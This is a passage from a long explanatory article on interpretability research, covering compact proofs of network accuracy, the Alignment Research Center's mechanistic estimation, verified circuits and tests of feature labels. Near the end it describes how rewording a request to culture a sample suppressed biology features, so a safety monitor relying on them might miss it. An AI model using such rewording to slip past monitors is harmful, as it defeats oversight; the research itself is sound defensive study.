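The theorem "this network is right at least 70.2% of the time" doesn't refer to attention or copying, so someone could prove it by brute force and learn nothing about the network's algorithm. Describing the algorithm makes a shorter proof possible, so Gross and colleagues suggest using proofs to grade descriptions. A better description should give a higher guaranteed accuracy for the same number of operations, or the same guarantee for fewer.

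Their measurements support this. Proofs that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the description more closely. In those networks, the pattern of giving more attention to larger numbers accounted for more of how the network set its attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for similar reasons, as a test of a mechanistic explanation's accuracy and simplicity, however researchers found the explanation.

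The parts of the proofs that could not be shortened are also informative. Gross and colleagues could not find a limit for the copying step that took little compute to calculate, apparently in part because they did not know how the network copies 64 numbers through a layer that holds only 32 values. But they also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks, so the method is better at evaluating explanations than at finding them.

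### What the theorem covers

The general theorem holds for every network of this design, including an untrained one with random weights. By itself, it doesn't establish how well any network performs. The number that the calculation returns applies only to one set of weights, so anyone who retrains the network has to run the calculation again, although its 34 million operations take a computer almost no time.

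The cubic guarantee varied little between the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. This is good reason to expect about 95% from the next network too, but it doesn't prove that training always produces such a network. Marchetti and colleagues proved something closer to that for their two-layer networks, under much more restrictive assumptions about training.

The guarantee also depends on how often each input occurs. Gross and colleagues assume that all 16.8 million inputs are equally likely, so a guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 of them, without identifying which ones. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only 2,401 of the possible inputs, about 0.014%. The theorem could therefore be true even if the network often failed for a person who only compared small numbers.

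The method can be adapted to other input distributions, but someone has to specify the distribution and define exactly what counts as a right answer. Both are easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody can do either exactly for a language model that answers questions from the public.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose a description leaves out 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by at most 0.01. If their signs are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.1. A prover who cannot rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a total change of 1.

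Additional layers make this worse, because each can amplify the errors of the one before. If every layer can double an incoming error and adds 0.01 of its own, the upper bound on the error after ten layers is about 10, roughly a thousand times the error from one layer, although the actual error may stay tiny throughout.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single attention layer. The matrix that sets the attention shares is very close to one simple pattern, but it is a product of several other matrices. When they simplified each of those separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their upper bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, so there may be no short proof either.

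Longer inputs, by contrast, caused little trouble. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. Running every input would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. So the obstacle on large networks is the amount of unexplained structure rather than the number of possible inputs. Some researchers estimate the typical effect of errors instead of bounding the worst case, but the result is no longer a proof.

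The networks in these experiments also lacked the nonlinear middle layer that most transformers have. Yip and colleagues analyzed such a layer in networks that add modulo 59. They had found that its neurons approximate an integral with thin rectangles. The curve being integrated cannot change by more than 2 per unit of angle, so the widths of the rectangles limit the total error. One pass through the 512 neurons is enough to compute a limit that holds for every pair of inputs.

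For the four main frequencies of one network, this limit was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Any limit below 100% is informative, and these are the first informative limits for a layer of this kind that didn't require trying every input. They are loose because Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to account for the partial cancellation between rectangles that cover too much in one place and too little in the next.

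### Using proofs to judge rival explanations

Researchers had proposed two explanations of how trained networks combine reorderings of a list, one based on multiplying matrices and the other on cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third and used proofs to compare it with the coset explanation. The paper mainly studied the 120 reorderings of five items, which give 14,400 pairs of inputs.

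In this account, the network represents the items as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and every reordering of the items swaps these points around. (Networks can also use other sets of points.) Each neuron deals with one pair of points. The account explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled earlier researchers. The common one needs five points and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points and 100 neurons.

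To turn an explanation into a guarantee, Wu and colleagues use four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network.
3. Work out a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

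A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. It produces an idealised network unlike the real one, so the differences in step 3 are large and few pairs pass. With the new explanation, step 2 also takes very little compute, because the idealised network is symmetrical enough for a single run to determine the result for every pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. All were 100% accurate, and proving this by brute force took an average of 2.2 seconds per network. A proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for all 100.

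When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of the networks did depart from the new explanation. In some, a direction that should have been the same for every neuron varied, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The 0% guarantees for the coset account are weaker evidence against it than they look, because a 0% guarantee can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that the prover made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into mathematics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they agree that the coset account correctly describes individual neurons. However, the account doesn't specify enough about how the neurons work together.

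Earlier support for the coset account came from interventions, in which researchers altered parts of a network and observed how its answers changed. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be right, and the results still appeared to support it. A tight guarantee is therefore better positive evidence than those interventions, at least for networks small enough to have one.

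### Axioms for a valid interpretation

Most networks are too large for a useful guarantee, but researchers can still agree on what an explanation has to get right. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for this. They treat an explanation as a readable program and divide both it and the network into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the program's terms, and another translates back. For inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, each of the following should hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

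- After any number of steps from the start, the program and the network are in matching states.
- Each single step of the program, if it starts from the network's own state, produces a matching result.
- Replacing the network's opening steps with the program's leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

Checking the steps one at a time is not enough, because small errors compound here too. If each of 20 steps goes wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program could go wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues tested the steps of their modular-addition algorithm individually but not in sequence.

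The main test case was a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula, such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)", can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 ways to assign true and false to the variables. The network was right 99.76% of the time. According to the explanation, the first block groups the symbols into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block respond to formulas that particular assignments make true. The network answers "yes" if any of these neurons is active.

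Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of what makes each neuron active. The simple version lists combinations, any one of which is enough. The other uses a decision tree, because some combinations actually make a neuron less active. The figures are upper limits, at 95% confidence, on how often each version disagrees with the network:

| Version | Disagrees about which neurons are active | Disagrees about the final answer |
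|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple version predicts the network's answers better but describes its inner state less accurately, so researchers who compared only the answers would have preferred the less faithful description.

The modular-addition algorithm passed all four tests, but the result depended on how its intermediate values were compared. These values are continuous, so the comparison needs a rule for when two of them count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches when they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the middle step failed completely. The result supports the algorithm as an account of what matters for the answer, but not of every number inside the network.

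These checks use random samples, so they take much less computation than proofs but guarantee nothing about inputs outside the sample. Palumbo and colleagues also regard the axioms as necessary but not always sufficient. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* similarly requires the parts of an explanation to be consistent with the network's behaviour, and adds a measure of complexity. Finding an explanation then means searching for the simplest description that is faithful enough, which resembles looking for the shortest proof.

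### Larger networks

Someone has to write a new proof by hand for each type of network and task, which is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it represents the activity of several layers with a single set of features. The method turns any crosscoder into a proof by putting an upper bound on the error at each layer and carrying that bound forward to the next.

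For a small language model that writes simple stories, the guarantee for the whole model was worthless, but the limits within one middle layer were informative. One large source of error is that the proof handles features separately, although several usually affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for about 30% of the total. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well. That should make later proofs tighter, but it doesn't stop errors from growing between layers.

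Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove something narrower about circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that are supposed to produce some behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, they connect a network and its circuit to the same input and use verification software to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount when the pixels of an image change slightly. In tests on small image classifiers, circuits that passed the usual test on sample images stayed within the limit for all such changes only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the data set. The verified circuits always did, and they were only slightly larger. Finding one took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual method.

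Different circuits can match the same network perfectly. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network whose output always equals its second input. One circuit uses a single component that copies that input. The other uses two components, one that copies the first input and one that computes the "exclusive or" of both inputs. Combining their results with another "exclusive or" gives the second input again. Both circuits are exactly right on every input, and neither contains the other. Proof can therefore eliminate bad explanations, but it doesn't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised, that one network may have many good ones.

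*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reached larger networks, including the language model GPT-2, by guaranteeing that the search for a circuit is stable rather than proving what the circuit computes. A circuit can change when researchers swap a few of the examples they used to find it. Anani and colleagues run the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that nearly always appear. Their theorem guarantees, with a stated level of confidence, that these parts would stay the same after any r changes to the examples. If each subset omits 90% of the examples on average and a part has to appear more than 95% of the time, their formula gives r = 5.

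In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certified limits on the errors of sparse autoencoders in language models, but only one layer at a time. As of 2026, guarantees for language models cover single layers or the search for circuits, and no one has proved a useful accuracy for a whole language model from a description of how it works.

### Proofs that a computer checks

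A long proof can contain mistakes, so some researchers now write proofs about machine learning in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) includes Lean proofs of five results about a training method, although they assume a few standard mathematical facts that Lean's library does not yet include in the required form. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) includes Lean proofs of its two central theorems about how error varies with a model's weights, and credits language models with making such work practical.

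Those theorems concern training methods and classes of models, like the general half of a compact proof. A theorem about one trained network also has to refer to the program that people run. That program rounds numbers, preprocesses its inputs and uses specialised code for speed, so a proof about an idealised version may not apply to it. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this problem by letting people define, run and verify a network within Lean.

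If AI systems can write and check these proofs, the work of proving a new general theorem for each type of network should matter much less. The unexplained errors would remain, because neither people nor AI systems can give a short argument that the errors cancel unless there is a short reason why they do.

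## Can an explanation be complete if no person can read it?

Anyone proving something about a network has to assume the worst about any errors they can't show will cancel. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, prefers to presume that such errors are unrelated until someone points out a connection. It also no longer requires that people understand the result. In its view, an explanation is any information that lets an algorithm deduce how the network behaves, even if it is as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable.

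### From proofs to estimates

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs, but its researcher Jacob Hilton concluded in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that proofs would not work for large networks, partly because their worst-case limits become too loose and partly because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Hilton gives the digits of π as an example. Mathematicians expect a tenth of them to be zeros because they know of no pattern that favours any digit, but they considered a proof out of reach.

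People can still make a good estimate in such cases. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, estimates how often k and k + 2 are both prime, for whole numbers k between e¹⁰⁰ and e¹⁰¹. About 1% of numbers that large are prime, so the estimate develops like this:

1. If the two events are independent, both happen for 1% of 1% of numbers, or 0.01%.
2. A prime of this size is odd, so k + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to 0.02%.
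3. The prime k is not a multiple of 3, which makes k + 2 more likely to be one. The estimate falls to 0.015%.

Similar corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about 0.013%. Each correction uses another fact about the structure of numbers, and without that fact the estimate can be well off, whereas a correct proof never needs revising in this way.

The centre called this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument, and now usually calls the resulting number a mechanistic estimate. It made such estimates for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, following the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds guaranteed by the proofs.

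### The matching sampling principle

The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, for every network design, some algorithm can deduce this average at least as accurately in about the same computing time, if given a suitable explanation of the particular network.

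In symbols, M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with weights θ. The input has two parts: c selects a question, and x is the random part to average over. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the question c and a tolerance ε. For every design there is a G, and for every θ there is a π, such that for every ε:

- length of π ≤ constant × length of θ
- running time of G ≤ constant × (time to run the network once) ÷ ε²
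- mean over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × mean over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x
- G is mechanistic

The second and third lines describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs, which is 10,000 inputs when ε is 0.01. The question c prevents cheating. If there were only one question, π could contain the answer, but π is too short to list the answers to every possible question.

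Suppose a network reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the real figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only the first ten bits affect the output, π can include that fact, and G can then run all 1,024 combinations of those bits to get the exact answer. There may be no reason why slightly fewer than half of the combinations give a 1. In that case, π describes the structure, and G computes the part that has no explanation.

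The centre hopes that an estimator that always at least matches sampling will do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose an output is dangerous only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Someone who knows the conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

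Knowing that π exists would be useless if nobody could find it, so a stronger version of the principle adds an explaining algorithm that tracks the network's training and builds up π in about the time that training takes.

### What "mechanistic" means

Ordinary sampling would satisfy the first three conditions without explaining anything, so only the last one makes the principle interesting. But Mike Winer admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the answer from the network's structure. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it.

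Winer illustrates the rule with the numbers below 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checked 1,000 numbers and found 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1 (made-up counts), the scores would sum to 40. Sampling would give an average of 40 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04. Mechanistic estimation would treat the unchecked scores as summing to zero and give 40 ÷ 2³⁰, which is almost zero.

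Both answers rely on the same checks, and the numbers to check could have been chosen at random in either case. The answers differ only in what they assume about the unchecked numbers. The mechanistic answer is better here because mathematicians have proved that the two scores are about equally common. If there were a pattern that nobody had noticed, the mechanistic answer could be badly wrong.

A definition is probably so hard to write because the rule is about the assumptions behind a calculation, and one calculation can often be justified in several ways. Until someone defines the term, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general. Researchers can still test whether a particular estimator beats sampling on a particular kind of network, as the centre's experiments do.

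### Forty bits of surprise

Besides comparing an estimate with sampling, the centre grades explanations by surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of guessing one coin toss correctly. Hilton's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 correct guesses. The circuit's last step is an "or", which gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this adds one bit for the explanation but lowers the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other adds 23 bits but leaves no further surprise, because "this or not this" is always true.

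An explanation counts as a full understanding if its total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the bits of selection that produced the network. The limit is therefore higher for a network that training has strongly shaped.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this to a collection of networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family learned to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network in that family takes only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the correct answer is the position of the smaller one. It has ten weights and two neurons, and it is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

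The network gives each position a score. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive whenever x₁ is the smaller number. The signs and rough sizes of the weights imply that the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge,

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. In four of the wedges, it is enough to check which of the two is larger to know that the network is always right.

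The line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, runs through the remaining two wedges. There the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and in the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. Inputs between the two lines get the wrong answer. They form two thin slivers, one on each side of the origin, which together span 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians and the test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

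1 ÷ (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The surprise adds up as follows:

| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
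| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after that. More than half of the total comes from the close agreement in the last two wedges, which would be very unlikely in a random network. Training probably had to produce that agreement to make the network accurate, so the Alignment Research Center considers it plausible that 40 bits matches the amount of selection.

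The analysis also shows how to remove the remaining errors. If every weight is set to 1 or −1 in the right pattern, then after reading both numbers the two neurons hold

max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁)

and the network only has to see which of them is positive. This hand-built network is never wrong. Better still, anyone who knows some algebra can follow the reasoning, so the example shows how to tell that an explanation is complete, but not that a complete one can be unreadable.

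### From 32 weights to 432

The next network the centre studied finds the second-largest of three numbers. It has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region separately would add too much surprise, so the researchers used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" understand the network. They also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

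The researchers had much less success with a network that reads ten numbers, which has 432 weights, 16 neurons and an accuracy of 95.3%. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so they looked for meaningful neurons instead. One neuron holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and another holds how much the most recent number raises that maximum. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the most recent one. Two more hold a similar gap, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum.

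Such quantities are useful because leaving out any number except the largest doesn't change the maximum, while leaving out the largest gives the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. The other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and the approximation errors are larger for more complicated neurons.

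Most interpretability researchers would consider this a good partial explanation. By the centre's standard it is incomplete, because nobody could use it to estimate the network's accuracy well. The standard is useful here because it reveals a gap that readers could easily miss when given a plausible account of a few neurons.

Explaining the 432-weight network was an open challenge as of January 2026. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the centre later that year, wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied with a description of private software that supposedly calculates this network's accuracy exactly from its weights. Its answer, 0.953019, matched a sampling estimate to all six decimal places. Sampling would need more than a hundred billion runs to reach that precision reliably, so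 I suspect both figures come from the same samples. Nobody from the centre confirmed the claim in that discussion.

### Wide random networks

The centre's clearest success is on networks that have not been trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take a network with random weights and estimate its average output without running it on any input. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain chain of layers in the grade example.) Their method has four steps:

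1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs, which are independent and follow a bell curve.
2. Calculate the means, variances and covariances of the activations in the first layer. For more accuracy, add statistics that involve three or more activations at a time.
3. Use these statistics to calculate those of the next layer, and continue to the end.
4. Return the mean of the output.

This works because activations in a wide random network nearly follow a bell curve, so a few statistics describe them well. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the method's running time grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. This makes it about n times faster when the network is wide enough. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a required precision so high that sampling would need roughly n² runs to reach it.

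Experiments with the more common ReLU function, on networks with 256 neurons per layer, support the theory. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling. With four, they needed 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare events, near one in 570,000, with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling that many runs would usually find no cases.

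These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method often runs slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code. In June the centre opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

The larger limitation is that a random network has learned nothing, so there is nothing to put in π. The theorem supports the idea that deduction can beat sampling, but it gives little evidence about whether explanations of learned behaviour exist or how to find them. The Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update an explanation after each step of training. This is much harder because training can make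 complicated relationships among many activations important, and the present method ignores most of them.

Earlier experiments on trained networks were less encouraging. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of work by Hilton's team, reports that in language models with one to four layers, methods that examined the network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but worse than the best methods that used only inputs and outputs.

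### Are such explanations too hard to find?

Christiano divides the centre's programme into two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly every surprising pattern they found, and he sees no reason why a neural network should differ except in size.

He is less confident that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. People have both found and explained mathematical patterns by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent, the search method that trains networks, can also find their explanations. He puts the chance of this below 50%, and the chance of achieving the centre's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

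The 432-weight network is evidence against the second bet. It takes very little computation to train, yet several researchers put substantial effort into explaining it and failed. The best reply is that they worked largely by hand, whereas the bet is about an automatic search that nobody has built yet. But Winer acknowledges that the centre does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and giving it to an estimator, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

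A more basic difficulty comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could extract an explanation from them. The Alignment Research Center plans to avoid the problem by recording structure as training creates it. That seems reasonable, but the method would be of little help with a network already trained without such a record.

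### What can people do with an explanation they can't read?

A commenter on Christiano's post asked what the centre's kind of explanation would look like for a chess program. Christiano answered that it should predict how often the program beats another from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. It should also help find positions where the program fails. If the program stopped playing to win in certain situations, the estimated chance of winning would drop there, but no output would describe the change in words.

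People could therefore use the explanation, but only by asking questions they had already stated precisely. The answers would be readable statements about the model, such as "this program wins 62% of games from here". Nobody could browse it for ideas, as a chemist might browse a list of rules. Christiano accepts this, and says it would "definitely not let you explain the rules of chess to a human".

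Checking the explanation is harder than using it. The matching sampling principle does not require G to verify that π is true. The Alignment Research Center argues that verification is unnecessary because a proof of the stronger version would guarantee accurate estimates on average over training runs. Verification would also multiply the running time by the number of weights, so it would take a billion times longer for a network with a billion weights.

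Without such a proof, people can compare the estimates with samples. This works well for common events, but the centre cares most about failures too rare to sample. Accurate estimates for events that happen once in a thousand runs give some reason to trust an estimate for an event that happens once in a billion, but a network might produce the rarer failures by a different mechanism that π leaves out.

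The Alignment Research Center wants people to understand the estimator, even if they can't read the explanations it uses. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* for the centre's contest favour methods that improve understanding over "opaque LLM-optimized code". Compact proofs divide the work between people and computers in a similar way. However, nobody has yet proved a general theorem that would let people trust the estimates for trained networks.

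## Can what a network has learned be put into words?

The Alignment Research Center is unusual in accepting explanations that no person can read. Most researchers who interpret networks aim for descriptions in plain English, and language models now write huge numbers of these for them. Checking whether a description is true takes much more effort than producing a plausible one.

### Features and labels

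A single neuron in a language model often responds to unrelated things, like the unit in an image model that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron helps represent many of them (summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

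A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. It takes the activations h at one layer and computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

reconstructed h = W₂f + b₂

The list of features f is much longer than the list of activations h, but training pushes most entries of f to zero, so a few active features have to account for each h. A sparse autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff tested on GPT-2 turns 768 activations into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time.

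That is too many features to label by hand, and they come from only one layer. So researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and use another language model to describe what they have in common. That description becomes the feature's label. Labels for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 include "mold growth and health implications" and "copyright / licensing".

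### Predicting the activations from the label

The standard check on such labels comes from Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced it for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). It has three steps:

1. Show a language model some text along with the neuron's activation at each word, and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give a language model the explanation without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each word.
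3. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones.

The score is based on the correlation between the two, so it is close to 1 if they rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with two candidate labels:

| | The | cat | chased | a | bee | home | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Predicted from "animals" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
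| Predicted from "cats" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Most of the explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Researchers have since applied the same idea to the features of sparse autoencoders, often testing the explanations with methods that need less computation.

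A label that passes this check accurately describes when a feature is active. The check doesn't test how the feature affects the model's output or whether it has anything to do with what the model learned.

### Good labels for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread. These copies had learned nothing, or at most kept the original model's way of representing words.

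A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the same language model was given passages with certain words marked and predicted whether the marked words were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but for the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the labels scored close to chance.

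The labels for the random networks were probably accurate. A random network still passes on information about the word it has just read, and its features tended to respond to one word or a few. Such a feature is easy to label correctly, but the label describes the text rather than anything the network computed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

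The result may depend on the subject. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language itself has a sparse structure that corresponds to meaning, because most words appear rarely. In chess, they suggest, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers similar results for other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotions. Researchers have likewise obtained plausible explanations of random networks from heat maps that highlight parts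 of an image, searches for circuits, and probes, which are simple models trained to predict some fact from a network's activations.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper tries this on three tasks:

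| What the probe predicts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beats guessing easily, but none is distinguishable from the random copies |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random copies |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia, 160 million parameters | The last layers clearly beat the random copies |

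The geography result qualifies the title. The numbers that represent each word before the first layer already predicted location with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end, but the trained layers preserved the information and seemed to add a little. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the trained layers with location information that was mostly already in their input.

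The test measures how much training added, so a network can fail it and still contain the information. A film review contains words like "awful", for example, and even a random network passes them on.

### One synonym, different features

Ladner and Althoff asked whether a model's active features stay the same when the wording changes. They chose a word with many meanings from each of 1,000 sentences and rewrote the part before it in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word with a synonym, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. For each method, they recorded the activations at the chosen word across all the versions and found the smallest box that contained them. They searched inside the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from the original 20.

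They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The averages across layers included:

| Model and method | One synonym | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the input of a layer's multilayer perceptron (the part after attention) to predict that perceptron's output. An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.13 means about five. GPT-2's sparse autoencoder did worst of the nine that Ladner and Althoff tested.

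These overlaps are also lower than those usually found between two real sentences, because the search could pick any point in the box, including points that no sentence produces. The paper's main example has the same limitation. The researchers changed "someone" to "somebody" in a request for instructions to "culture a sample", and searched specifically for a point that suppressed four features about biology. At that point, the four features dropped out of the eight most active, so a safety monitor that relied on them might have let the request through. The new sentence itself might not suppress them.

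Ladner and Althoff also note that GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the edits that replaced one word with a synonym. In those cases, the different features may correctly describe a change in what the model is doing.

A search like this can only show that the overlap falls at least so far. To guarantee a minimum overlap, Ladner and Althoff calculated the lowest and highest value that each feature can take anywhere in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. In one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the original 20 met this condition, so the true worst-case overlap lies between that number and the overlap the search found. Retraining the autoencoder to allow for such changes cut the certified limit on its reconstruction error by about 90% and reduced its active features from 74 to 14. Yet it did little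 to keep the same features active, which suggests that much of the instability is in GPT-2.

### Translating activity directly into text

A feature's label stays the same wherever the feature appears. Newer tools write a fresh description of a particular set of activations instead.

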